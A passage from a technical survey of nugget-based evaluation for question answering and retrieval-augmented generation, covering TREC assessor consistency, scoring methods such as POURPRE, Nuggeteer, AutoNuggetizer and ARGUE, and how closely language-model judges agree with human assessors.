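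| Evidence | Is there evidence that China was involved in human organ transplants from Chinese prisoners? | 0.86 |
| Relationship | What financial relationships exist between drug companies and universities? | 0.83 |
| Effect | What effect does aspirin have on coronary heart disease? | 0.81 |
| Position | What is John McCain's position on the Moral Majority or the Christian Coalition? | 0.54 |

There were only six questions of each type, so the exact figures mean little, but the low overlap for positions is plausible. Ruthven and colleagues read through the less consistent cases, and the nuggets that assessors had found only once seemed more abstract than those they had found both times. Assessors may have to infer a politician's attitude from several remarks, whereas they can look for a direct mention of a drug shipment.

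Assessors were no more consistent about vital nuggets than about okay ones. They were somewhat less consistent on questions where they found few nuggets in any run. Their consistency was not detectably related to how much they knew about the topic or how confident they felt.

Small error rates add up over a whole answer. Suppose an answer contains four vital nuggets, and each has a 13% chance of getting a different verdict when judged again. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one verdict changes is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. Lin and Zhang (2007), in *Deconstructing nuggets*, studied this problem using identical answers that assessors had judged twice in the same 2006 task. They used the results to simulate assessors' behaviour and estimate how much scores vary because of matching alone, so that researchers would know how far to trust a difference between two systems.

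The 2004 and 2006 comparisons measured how well assessors agreed with their own earlier decisions when using a list they had written themselves. Two different people would probably agree less often. Ruthven and colleagues point out that 0.85 is higher than most published figures for agreement between assessors. *The Great Nugget Recall* found that language models appeared stricter than NIST's assessors at matching.

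An assessor can also make two kinds of matching error. They can miss a fact that is in the answer, which raises a false alarm that someone has to check, or credit a fact that isn't there, which hides a real omission. Counting changed verdicts doesn't show which error occurred, because it doesn't show which verdict was right.

### Averaging opinions or representing readers

Dang and Lin themselves raise the objection that a pyramid score reflects the opinion of "a mythical average user", whereas a single assessor's score reflects that of a real person. In the Prince Edward example, nobody gave the six nuggets the weights they have in the pyramid.

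Two traditions lie behind this objection. In parsing, where people mark the grammar of sentences mainly for use by other programs, researchers write detailed guidelines to make annotators agree, and treat disagreement as error. Researchers who evaluate search engines have generally accepted that people want different things. They have let one assessor decide for each topic and expected systems to handle the variation. They defend this by pointing out that the rankings of systems barely change when someone else does the judging.

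Recent evidence supports that defence only in part. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers rejudge documents from a 2019 TREC evaluation for relevance to a query, not for nuggets. The overlap between assessors was only 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three earlier studies, yet the new judgments produced much the same ranking of systems as the old ones (tau = 0.897). But some systems did substantially worse with the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same test had fitted these systems to the original assessors' opinions. Even if an assessor represents a real user, a system fitted to that assessor may serve other users less well.

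As a compromise, Dang and Lin propose scoring the answer once for each assessor, using only that person's labels, and then averaging the scores. They call this macro-averaging and call the original pyramid method micro-averaging. In their view, the pyramid method assumes that some facts are interesting in themselves and that votes reveal which, whereas macro-averaging assumes only that a particular reader with particular needs wants a particular fact.

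Dang and Lin average F-scores, but recall alone is enough to show how the method works. The table applies it to the two Prince Edward answers, with letters for the other seven assessors:

| Labels from | Nuggets labelled vital | Recall, chapel and courtship | Recall, Queen's delight and titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary assessor, first time | chapel, courtship | 1 | 0 |
| Primary assessor, second time | chapel | 1 | 0 |
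| A | chapel, titles, Queen's delight | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | Queen's delight | 0 | 1 |
| C | chapel, titles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | titles, divorces | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | chapel, courtship, titles | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| F | chapel, courtship | 1 | 0 |
| G | Queen's delight, divorces | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.39 |

The averages happen to equal the pyramid's figures for these two answers. They generally differ slightly, because the pyramid weights each assessor's recall by the number of nuggets that assessor labelled vital, while the macro-average weights all assessors equally. Assessor A, who labelled three nuggets vital, has three times as much influence on the pyramid as B, who labelled one. For an answer that mentions only the chapel, the pyramid gives 0.33 and the macro-average gives 0.35.

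In the 2006 data, the choice between the pyramid score and the macro-average hardly mattered, since their correlation was 0.996 for runs and 0.985 for single questions. The two scores are also always zero for the same answers. An answer with a pyramid score above zero must contain a nugget that at least one assessor called vital, so its score from that assessor is above zero, and therefore its macro-average is too. Dang and Lin recommend the pyramid for people building systems, who need to know which facts to aim for, and the macro-average for evaluators, who want to know how well an answer serves a range of readers.

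Both averages can stay high when an answer omits a fact that only a few people consider vital. Suppose nine pharmacists label three facts about simvastatin. All nine consider its effect on cholesterol and the symptoms of muscle damage vital, but only one considers the clarithromycin warning vital. An answer that includes the first two facts but omits the warning has a pyramid recall of 18/19, or 0.95, and a macro-averaged recall of 0.96, and either score would reassure a doctor who is about to prescribe clarithromycin.

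If disagreement is noise, the lone vote is probably a mistake and should count for little. This holds if assessors' errors are scattered, but not if the other eight all forgot the same interaction. If the disagreement is real, the eight may have been thinking of a patient who takes no other medicine, while the ninth was thinking of this patient. The doctor then needs the ninth pharmacist's list, and averaging it with the others hides it. Either way, the individual scores are more informative than the average. In this example, the lowest score is 0.67, and the nugget that lowered it is the one to investigate.

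Votes also measure how many people consider a fact vital, not how much harm its absence would do. Dang and Lin considered having each assessor rate importance on a scale, which would have let one person register a strong concern. They rejected the idea because yes-or-no labels take much less time.

A more cautious rule would require every fact that any assessor calls vital. For Prince Edward's wedding, this would make five of the six nuggets compulsory, whereas a majority of the nine sets of labels would require only the chapel. The cautious rule is less likely to miss a dangerous omission, but it lets any one assessor lengthen the list. With ten sets of labels for AARP, it would require eight of the nine nuggets, including both versions of the product-endorsement nugget.

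## How do programs and language models do the assessors' work?

An assessor writes the nugget list for a question once, but then has to check every system's answer against it. In the early years of nugget scoring, a research group that changed its system had to either judge the new answers itself or wait for the next TREC to learn whether the change had helped. The first programs therefore automated the checking, called nugget assignment, and left people to write the lists, but language models can now do both.

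### Counting shared words

POURPRE, which Lin and Demner-Fushman introduced in 2005, relies on the likelihood that an answer containing a nugget also contains many of its words. Answers at the time were lists of text fragments. For each nugget, the program takes three steps:

1. Count how many of the nugget's words appear in each fragment.
2. Divide each count by the number of words in the nugget.
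3. Keep the highest result as the nugget's match score.

Suppose a nugget consists of the words A B C D, and an answer has the fragments "A", "B C D", "D" and "A D". The second fragment contains three of the nugget's four words, more than any other fragment, so the match score is 3/4. Matches from different fragments are not combined, which limits the credit for chance matches.

The match scores then replace the assessor's yes-or-no verdicts in the F-score. If an answer's match scores for three vital nuggets are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, its recall is 2/3.

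A match score of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because an answer either contains a fact or doesn't. Lin and Demner-Fushman give examples that show why people had assumed matching needed a human. For "Who is Al Sharpton?", the nugget was "Harlem civil rights leader" and one system returned "New York civil rights activist". Two of the nugget's four words match, so the score is 0.5. For shingles, the nugget was that capsaicin, a substance from chilli peppers, relieves the pain. A system returned a fragment about an epilepsy drug that also relieves it. Three of the nugget's six words match, so this scores 0.5 too, although it is about a different drug.

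Negation causes worse errors. For the nugget "Patients must not take clarithromycin with simvastatin", the contradictory sentence "Patients can take clarithromycin with simvastatin" scores 0.71 because it contains five of the nugget's seven words. The paraphrase "Never combine the antibiotic and the statin" scores 0 because it contains none of them.

POURPRE could still rank systems. With b set to 3, its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.886 with the official ones for 2003, 0.833 for 2004 and 0.709 for 2005. ROUGE, an existing word-overlap measure for summaries, reached at best 0.816, 0.786 and 0.675. POURPRE performed about as well when Lin and Demner-Fushman gave it ROUGE's way of matching words, so its advantage came mainly from scoring each nugget separately and following TREC's rules for vital nuggets and length. Giving rare words more weight did not help, and neither did correcting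 typing errors in the 2005 nuggets.

Word matching worked as well as it did because the systems mostly copied sentences from news articles, and many nuggets used the wording of the same articles. It failed on the top-scoring run of 2005, in which the University of Maryland participant summarised the articles in his own words. Lin and Demner-Fushman expected their word-matching measure to "outlive its usefulness" at some point. Today's language models also write their own sentences, so counting shared words is a poor way to check their output.

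### Reusing earlier judgments

*Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) replaced the fractional match scores with a yes-or-no decision on each nugget, like an assessor's. The program first checks whether a human has already judged the same fragment and, if so, copies the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the fragment for words and short phrases that also appear in the nugget. Each match adds to the fragment's score, and the program credits the nugget if the total passes a threshold.

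A word or phrase adds more if it is rare in news articles, and also if few of the question's other nuggets contain it. Marton and Radul call this second factor informativeness:

Informativeness = 1 − (nuggets that contain the phrase ÷ all nuggets for the question)

NIST's list for the physicist Enrico Fermi has seven nuggets. Only one contains "neutrino", so that word's informativeness is 6/7, or 0.86. Two contain "atomic bomb", which scores 0.71, and six contain "the", which scores 0.14.

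| Questions | Runs | Tau, POURPRE | Tau, Nuggeteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, definition | 54 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| 2004, Other | 63 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| 2005, Other | 72 | 0.709 | 0.858 |

Nuggeteer appears clearly better on the later questions, but Marton and Radul warn against reading much into the differences. Both programs used thresholds that their developers had chosen for working well on these same runs. When Marton and Radul set Nuggeteer's thresholds for 2003 by a method designed to avoid this, its tau fell from 0.879 to 0.837.

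They also compared the program's individual verdicts with the assessors'. Precision is the share of the program's credited nuggets that the assessors had also credited, and recall is the share of the assessors' credited nuggets that the program found. With precision and recall weighted equally, the combined score was 0.66 for 2003, 0.70 for 2004 and 0.86 for 2005. These scores are somewhat too low because, when several fragments contained the same nugget, the program credited the first fragment and the assessors credited the best one. The 2005 score may also be too high, because the runs were anonymous and so the program could learn from other runs by the group it was being tested on.

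To learn more from past judgments, Marton and Radul let the program compare new fragments with fragments that assessors had accepted, as well as with the nugget itself. This did not clearly improve or worsen the results overall, but it did produce some false matches. One accepted fragment was a long sentence about the composer Aaron Copland and American music, which mentioned in passing that he was born in Brooklyn. Another system's fragment came from the same sentence but broke off just before "Brooklyn-born". It shared so many phrases with the accepted fragment that the program credited it with the nugget about Copland's birthplace. Assessors had recorded which fragments contained a nugget, but not which words expressed it. False matches are the more dangerous kind of error for anyone looking for omissions, because they mark a missing fact as present.

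Marton and Radul also used the program to draft judgments of the best "Other" run of 2005, then corrected the draft by hand in about six hours, without access to the official verdicts. They found 90% of the nuggets that NIST had credited, and NIST had credited 78% of the nuggets they found. The overlap is roughly 0.7, compared with 0.85 when NIST's assessors judged the same answers twice. This is only one run, but it supports the suspicion that two people agree less with each other than one person does with himself.

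### AutoNuggetizer step by step

Language models can compare meanings as well as words, and can write the nugget list too. AutoNuggetizer, which *The Great Nugget Recall* describes, does both. Its developers built it for the first RAG track, at TREC 2024, where systems answered 301 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing using a collection of 113 million web passages. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, carries out every step after the first:

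1. **Select passages.** A separate program called UMBRELA has a language model grade how relevant each retrieved passage is to the question. AutoNuggetizer uses every passage with a grade of at least "related". If assessors have graded the passages, the organisers can use those grades instead.
2. **Write the list.** The model receives the question, up to ten passages and the current list, which starts empty. Its instructions are to update the list so that it best provides the information the question requires. A nugget can have up to 12 words and the list up to 30 nuggets, in order of importance and without repetition. The model then receives the next passages and the updated list, until none are left.
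3. **Label importance.** The model receives the question and up to ten nuggets at a time, and labels each one vital or okay.
4. **Shorten the list.** The program keeps the 20 most important nuggets. This usually removes a few okay nuggets and occasionally some vital ones.
5. **Match the answer.** The model receives the question, an answer and up to ten nuggets, and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

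Several of these choices could affect which omissions the method can find. In step 2, the model can drop an early fact from the list to make room for later ones. It also has instructions to prefer nuggets that provide "more interesting information". That suited the old "Other" questions, which asked for anything of interest, but it could lead the model to leave out a drug warning that is dull but essential. In step 3, the model decides what is vital using only the question, the nuggets and its general knowledge. It gets neither the passages nor any description of the reader, so it could not know that the doctor asking about simvastatin is about to prescribe clarithromycin.

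Voorhees defined a nugget as a fact on which an assessor could give a yes-or-no verdict, but step 5 allows a third verdict. The strict scores remove it again by treating partial support as no support:

All strict = fully supported nuggets ÷ all nuggets on the list

Vital strict = fully supported vital nuggets ÷ vital nuggets on the list

Vital strict is the track's main measure. It is the same recall that Voorhees used in 2003, without the length allowance or the F-score. The organisers limited answers to 400 words instead.

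*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also defines scores that give half credit for partial support. One of these scores counts each okay nugget as half a vital one.

### One answer and two lists

One of the 2024 questions was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". It refers to the triangular trade between Europe, Africa and the Americas, in which European merchants exchanged goods for enslaved Africans. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that African rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to European traders for gold, guns and other goods, and that the trade could not have succeeded without these rulers.

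*The Great Nugget Recall* shows five sample nuggets from each of two lists for this question. GPT-4o wrote the first list and matched the answer to it. An assessor made the second list by editing a model's draft and matched the answer to it by hand.

| List | What African rulers did | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | supported |
| Automatic | Waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not supported |
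| Automatic | Exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly supported |
| Automatic | Were crucial for the trade's scale | vital | supported |
| Automatic | Increased internal slavery through the trade | okay | partly supported |
| Edited | Sold slaves to European traders | vital | supported |
| Edited | Sold war captives to European traders | okay | not supported |
| Edited | Sold criminals to European traders | okay | not supported |
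| Edited | Sold debtors to European traders | okay | not supported |
| Edited | Had a lasting negative impact on Africa | okay | not supported |

On the automatic sample, the answer contains two of the four vital nuggets but not the one other nugget, so its vital strict score is 2/4 and its all strict score is 2/5. On the edited sample, it contains the only vital nugget and none of the other four, so its scores are 1/1 and 1/5.

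These are samples and not the full lists, and the perfect vital score is misleading. Pradeep and colleagues print both lists in full:

| | Automatic list | Edited list |
|---|---|---|
| Vital strict, five-nugget sample | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Vital strict, full list | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| All strict, five-nugget sample | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| All strict, full list | 6/15 = 0.40 | 5/18 = 0.28 |

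The edited list has five more vital nuggets, and the assessor found none of them in the answer. So the answer looked complete on the sample but lacks most of what the assessor required.

Some of the gap between 0.44 and 0.17 comes from the matching. Both full lists include the vital nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts", worded identically. GPT-4o marked it as supported and the assessor did not, perhaps because the answer mentions the coast but no forts. The assessor was more generous about guns, marking "received firearms for slaves" as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked "exchanged slaves for firearms" as only partially supported.

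Giving credit for partial support can also change the score. GPT-4o marked three of the nine vital nuggets as partly supported, so half credit would raise the automatic vital score from 0.44 to 0.61. The edited score would stay at 0.17 because the assessor marked no nuggets as partly supported for this answer.

The rest of the gap comes from differences between the lists. Pradeep and colleagues also print the list that the model produced from the passages the assessors had judged relevant, the same passages used for the edited list. The sale of "war captives, criminals, and debtors" is one vital nugget on the model's list but three okay nuggets on the assessor's. An answer that mentions none of these groups therefore loses vital recall only on the model's list. The reverse is true of the coastal forts and the alliances with European traders, which the model labelled okay and the assessor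 labelled vital.

### How much time the drafts save

NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per topic to write a nugget list from scratch, and about an hour to edit the model's draft. The model wrote 30 nuggets without importance labels. The assessor could add, delete or combine nuggets while looking at the relevant passages, and then decided which were vital. *The Great Nugget Recall* takes the hour spent editing as a sign that the assessors thought about the drafts rather than simply approving them.

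At those rates, lists for all 301 questions would take about 750 hours to write or 300 hours to edit. Matching nuggets to answers takes additional time. A list written or edited by an assessor had about 14 nuggets, so checking 45 answers to one question required about 630 verdicts. NIST had time to do this for only 56 questions and 45 of the 146 runs, or about 2,500 answers. The automatic version scored every run on every question, almost 44,000 answers.

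*The Great Nugget Recall* suggests that when assessors edit a model's draft list of nuggets, the draft may anchor them, so that the edited list resembles the model's more than a list written from scratch would. An assessor who starts from 30 plausible nuggets may also be less likely to think of one that is missing.

The automatic lists were longer than the human ones, with about 18 nuggets per question, and a larger share of their nuggets were vital. On the 36 questions for which assessors edited a draft, the automatic lists had about 12 vital nuggets each and the edited lists about nine. An answer may therefore get a lower vital score on an automatic list only because the model labeled more nuggets vital.

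### Longer questions in 2025

The 2025 RAG track replaced short search queries with requests of several sentences, which the organisers call narratives. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a reader who wants to know how sport affects society, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side", and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. An answer can cover some of these subjects thoroughly and ignore the others.

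The organisers therefore divided each request into parts, or sub-narratives. One model proposed up to ten, a larger model refined them, and people checked and corrected the result. The sport request has nine parts, such as "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports".

They also changed how AutoNuggetizer writes its lists. Four models draft nuggets separately: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking 32B. GPT-4.1 then merges the drafts and removes duplicates. A fact that one model overlooks can still reach the list through another, but only if it appears in the selected documents.

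GPT-4.1 then assigns each nugget to a part of the question, and creates a new part if none fits. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with five nuggets and one answer:

| Nugget | Part of the question | Verdict | Part covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial (vital) | Athlete compensation | full support | yes |
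| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride (vital) | Cultural influence | partial support | no |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management (vital) | Business influences | partial support | no |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Societal impact | full support | yes |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Business influences | no support | no |

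The answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets, so its vital strict score is 1/3. But it covers two of the four parts, one of them through a non-vital nugget.

It is easier to score well on coverage than on vital nuggets. People did all the judging for 20 runs on 22 of the 105 requests, working from edited lists, and every run scored higher on coverage. The best run fully supported 39% of the vital nuggets on average but covered 70% of the parts. A low coverage score clearly indicates that an answer has ignored whole subjects, but a high score is only weak evidence that the answer is complete. If one part of the doctor's question were "what to avoid with simvastatin", an answer could cover it by warning about grapefruit juice and still omit clarithromycin.

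In 2025, NIST divided the work between assessors and models in three ways. In the first, models did everything after the parts of the question were fixed. In the second, assessors edited the nuggets and assigned them to parts, and a model matched the answers to the nuggets. In the third, the assessors also did the matching. When editing, assessors could reword a nugget, split it or change its importance.

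### Nuggets as questions and answers

When a nugget is written as a claim, recall doesn't distinguish an answer that contradicts it from one that omits it. If the nugget is that patients must not combine clarithromycin with simvastatin, a summary that says the combination is safe loses as much recall as one that never mentions clarithromycin, because neither supports the nugget, although the first summary is more dangerous.

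*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) points out this problem and proposes writing each nugget as a question with a list of acceptable answers. A report can then answer the question correctly, answer it incorrectly or not address it. The paper's framework, ARGUE, is for long reports with citations, and links every acceptable answer to the documents that support it.

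In their worked example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record as the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The assessor's list has five questions:

| Question | An acceptable answer | Answered in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| When did *Avatar* first take the record? | 2010 | no |
| When did *Endgame* take the record? | July 2019 | yes |
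| What did the studio do to *Endgame* to get it there? | Added footage | yes |
| When did *Avatar* retake the record? | 2021 | no |
| What event led to *Avatar* taking the record? | Re-release in China | yes |

The machine-generated report has 16 sentences. ARGUE applies up to eight yes-or-no checks to each one, such as whether it has a citation, whether the cited document supports it and whether it answers one of the questions. Five sentences pass all the checks they need to and earn credit. The other 11 do not affect the score, because they are introductory, repeat an earlier point or correctly cite something that is not on the list. Precision is therefore 5/5. Three of the five credited sentences are about the re-release in China and count only once towards recall, which is 3/5. Despite its perfect precision, the report gives only one of the three dates that the reporter needed.

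The list of acceptable answers has to be thorough. If the right answer is "June", the list should also include "26 June". Otherwise, a checker could not tell that more specific answer from a wrong one such as "12 June". A list of questions can also include one that the documents do not answer, so that a report earns credit for saying that the information is unavailable. There is no obvious way to give this credit using a list of claims drawn from the documents.

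Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge that ARGUE's questions and answers suit simple facts better than complex information spread over several sentences. ARGUE also gives a report credit for a nugget only if the report cites a suitable document, so a fact stated without a citation counts as missing. That is reasonable for a test of reports with citations, but an overseer looking for omissions would have to check the text before concluding that the fact isn't there.

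*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) turned the framework into a working program. A language model performs the checks that require judgment, and the program looks up the rest. Each nugget is either an OR nugget, which needs only one of its acceptable answers, or an AND nugget, which needs them all. The program collects correct answers from the whole report, so different sentences can supply different parts of an AND nugget. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers correctly, and a weighted version counts vital nuggets as 1 and okay nuggets as 0.5.

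Choosing the wrong nugget type can hide an omission. Suppose the question is "Which antibiotics must patients not take with simvastatin?" and the answers are clarithromycin and the related drug erythromycin. An AND nugget requires both answers, but if the nugget is mislabeled as OR, a report that names only erythromycin gets full credit.

Auto-ARGUE comes with a viewer that shows which questions each report answered correctly or incorrectly, and which sentences were responsible. This could be more useful to an overseer than an average score. Walden and colleagues tested the program on 51 runs from a 2024 TREC task in which systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Russian or Persian documents. People had written all the nuggets, 10 to 20 per topic, and the program's rankings agreed well with the assessors'. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a later task on multilingual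 reports, for which assessors also wrote the nuggets. The track received 61 runs, and Auto-ARGUE scored both the short and the long reports.

### Generating the questions automatically

Mayfield and colleagues wanted people to write the nuggets, even if a program does the scoring. They argued that if a model wrote the nuggets, the evaluation might reward systems for resembling that model. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-stage program to write the nuggets as well, so that people don't have to prepare each new topic by hand.

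In the first stage, a language model summarises each relevant document in its original language, because earlier work had found that models write questions about minor details when they work from full documents. The model then writes one to six question-and-answer pairs in English from each summary. It writes the answer before the question, which is meant to keep it from inventing facts.

The second stage merges duplicates. One document might produce "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" with the answer "305 feet", and another "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" with the answer "93 meters". A small model finds pairs of questions with similar wording or meaning, and a larger one checks whether they are equivalent. The program combines equivalent questions into one nugget with both answers. In a list of claims, the two heights could have become separate nuggets, counting the same fact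 twice. A model then removes implausible answers and labels each nugget AND or OR.

The third stage chooses 20 nuggets per topic. The program scores each candidate on 19 criteria, including clarity, relevance and fit with the reader's goal and background. A classifier combines the scores. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish human-written nuggets from generated ones that had no human-written equivalent.

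They compared this with two simpler ways of choosing, using reports from the 2025 multilingual task. Auto-ARGUE scored the reports once with the generated nuggets and once with the human-written ones, and they measured how well the two rankings agreed:

| How the program chose the 20 nuggets | Tau |
|---|---|
| The 19 criteria | 0.734 |
| At random | 0.591 |
| The most common questions | 0.541 |

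Choosing the most common questions applies the logic of the nugget pyramid to documents. It assumes that a fact mentioned in many of them is probably important. Here it did slightly worse than choosing at random. Li and colleagues had expected this kind of weakness, because an essential fact can appear in only a few documents. A warning about one drug combination could easily be such a fact.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. Tau was 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs, as in the comparison above, but 0.319 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to ten runs from a system that used Llama to generate its own nuggets before writing its report. These runs received inflated scores on the Llama list, which is the circularity that Mayfield and colleagues had warned about. Using Claude for the list avoided the problem here only because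 no group had built a similar system on Claude.

Even the better lists did not cover the same facts as the human ones. For one of the 2024 task's topics, the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of the assessors' ten questions with the most similar question DoGMaTiQ had generated. The questions in only two pairs could be answered with the same information. In the other eight, the paired questions overlapped in subject, such as the meteorite's composition or age, but differed in exactly what a report had to say to answer them.

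## How closely do automatic scores match human ones?

DoGMaTiQ's questions about the Murchison meteorite mostly differed from the assessors' questions, but question lists like that one ranked systems in a similar order to human lists. Research on automatic scoring has likewise found that models and people agree well about which systems are best, but much less about single answers.

*The Great Nugget Recall* reports the most detailed comparison, from the 2024 RAG track. NIST's assessors judged 45 runs on 56 topics by hand, without seeing the model's judgments. They used nugget lists they had edited from a model's draft for 36 topics and lists they had written themselves for the other 20. AutoNuggetizer scored the same answers, using GPT-4o both to write the lists and to match the answers to them.

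### Agreement about systems

Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of the 45 runs was high:

| Human lists | Topics | Tau, vital strict | Tau, all strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited from a draft | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited from a draft, fewer topics | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Written by hand | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Forty-five runs form 990 pairs. A tau of 0.887 means that the two rankings put about 56 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.727 means about 135.

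Some of the drop in tau for hand-written lists comes from having fewer topics, since cutting the edited set to 20 topics also lowers tau. The rest may be because the model's drafts influenced the people who edited them, which makes the hand-written lists the more independent test.

Including weak systems can also raise tau, because almost any judge can tell a good system from a very poor one, and each such pair counts as much as a pair of closely matched top systems. Li and colleagues describe an analysis by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz of automatic judgments of whether documents are relevant. Tau was 0.89 across 75 systems but only 0.51 among the best 20, so the judgments were much less useful for choosing between two leading systems than the first figure suggests.

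Li and colleagues tested their own nuggets on the 12 runs that groups had marked as their highest priority, one per group. Tau was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for all 59 runs. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups set their priorities before anyone knew the results, so the 12 runs were not necessarily the best.

### Agreement about single answers

*The Great Nugget Recall* also computed tau separately for each topic and averaged the results, which gave values from 0.360 to 0.539, depending on the lists and the score. For the vital strict score with edited lists, the average was 0.490. This means that, leaving ties aside, the model's scores and the assessor's ranked two answers to the same question in opposite orders in about a quarter of cases, compared with about 6% for whole runs.

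An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Two systems answer four questions, each with five vital nuggets, and an assessor and a model score their recall:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, assessor | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| System A, model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| System B, assessor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
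| System B, model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The averages are identical, so tau for the two runs is 1. But the assessor's and the model's scores rank the systems in opposite orders on questions 2 and 3, so tau is −1 for those questions and 1 for the other two, which averages 0. On question 4, the model gives system A full marks for an answer that, according to the assessor, lacks two of the five vital nuggets.

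A third calculation pooled every answer to every topic into one ranking. Tau was lower again, between 0.297 and 0.438. One likely reason is that the model's list can be harder than the assessor's on one topic and easier on another. This shifts all the scores for a topic together, so the order within the topic stays the same but comparisons between topics become less reliable. An overseer who sets one pass mark for answers to many different questions is comparing across topics in this way.

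### How much the lists contribute

To separate the two steps, the same study had GPT-4o match answers to the assessors' own lists.

| Vital strict, edited lists | Model does everything | Model only matches |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau within topics | 0.490 | 0.662 |
| Tau, all answers pooled | 0.328 | 0.599 |

Hand-written lists showed a similar improvement. The pooled figure improved most, as expected if lists of unequal difficulty had been distorting it. *The Great Nugget Recall* suggests that keeping human lists and automating the matching may be a good compromise, since matching takes much of the assessors' time.

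Differences between the nugget lists therefore account for a good part of the disagreement. This doesn't necessarily mean the model chose badly, since two assessors would also have written different lists. Even when GPT-4o and the assessor used the same list, they disagreed about which answer was better for roughly one pair in six.

### Error rates for single facts

The edited lists produced roughly 23,000 verdicts, one for each nugget in each answer. The assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases, and GPT-4o agreed on about two thirds of those (23.8% of all cases). The assessors found no support in 57.9% of cases, and GPT-4o agreed on about 82% of those (47.6% of all cases). I derived the ratios here and below from the study's published percentages.

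With partial support treated as no support, as in the strict scores, subtracting the agreed cases from each side's totals gives the full picture:

| Who found full support | Edited lists | Hand-written lists |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Only the assessor | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Only GPT-4o | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 61.0% | 63.9% |

If we assume that the assessors were always right, GPT-4o wrongly marked a third of the facts that the answers contained as not fully present on the edited lists (11.8/35.6). It overlooked about 5% of the omissions (3.4/64.4). That second rate is low, but one in eight of the facts that GPT-4o marked as present was not fully there (3.4/27.2).

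False alarms, in which a complete answer is marked incomplete, would be the more frequent problem. Edited lists had about nine vital nuggets each. If GPT-4o's errors were independent and equally likely for every nugget, it would find all nine in a complete answer only about 3% of the time. Errors within one answer are probably correlated, so the real figure may well be higher. Even so, an overseer who accepted only perfect scores would reject most complete answers.

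A more lenient rule would count partial support as enough. GPT-4o used that label for 18.7% of its verdicts on edited lists, nearly three times as often as the assessors (6.6%), so the choice of rule makes a large difference. Under the lenient rule, GPT-4o wrongly flags as missing about 15% of the facts that the assessors found at least partly present. But it also gives some credit for 18% of the facts that they found entirely absent. For a clarithromycin warning, the strict rule would probably be better, despite its extra false alarms.

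People are not perfectly consistent either. On the overlap measure from the 2006 consistency study, agreement between GPT-4o and the assessors is 0.61, compared with 0.85 for assessors repeating their own judgments and roughly 0.7 for outside researchers rejudging a run. The questions and answers were different, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o agreed with the assessors less than another person would have.

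### When the assessor may be wrong

In all these error rates, an error is a disagreement with one assessor's verdict. *The Great Nugget Recall* cautions that its data compare a single set of human verdicts with those from a single model and prompt, so they can't show how much two assessors would have disagreed. A second assessor might have agreed with GPT-4o on some of the verdicts counted as errors.

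*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three collections of human ratings by how well the raters agreed. For every criterion it studied, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus. Combining the ratings into one label hides this disagreement, and an automatic judge that differs from the label on a contested item may be doing no worse than a person would.

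The paper therefore compares judges with individual people. One test measures how well one rater matches the median of the others, which sets a standard for the judge to meet. Another treats the judge as an extra rater and checks whether it agrees with each person as well as they agree with one another. To apply either test to nuggets, several people would have to match the same answers to the same list.

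*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares human and automatic scoring on a simpler task, deciding whether GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes agreed with official answers. Two of the paper's authors rated the answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.88. A model judge agreed with the human verdict 88.3% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74, close to the agreement between the two humans but below it.

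The judge was stricter than people in nearly all of their disagreements. It rejected 15% of the answers people had accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those they had rejected. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were true but not specific enough. A person checking for omissions might agree with the judge on those.

### Newer judges

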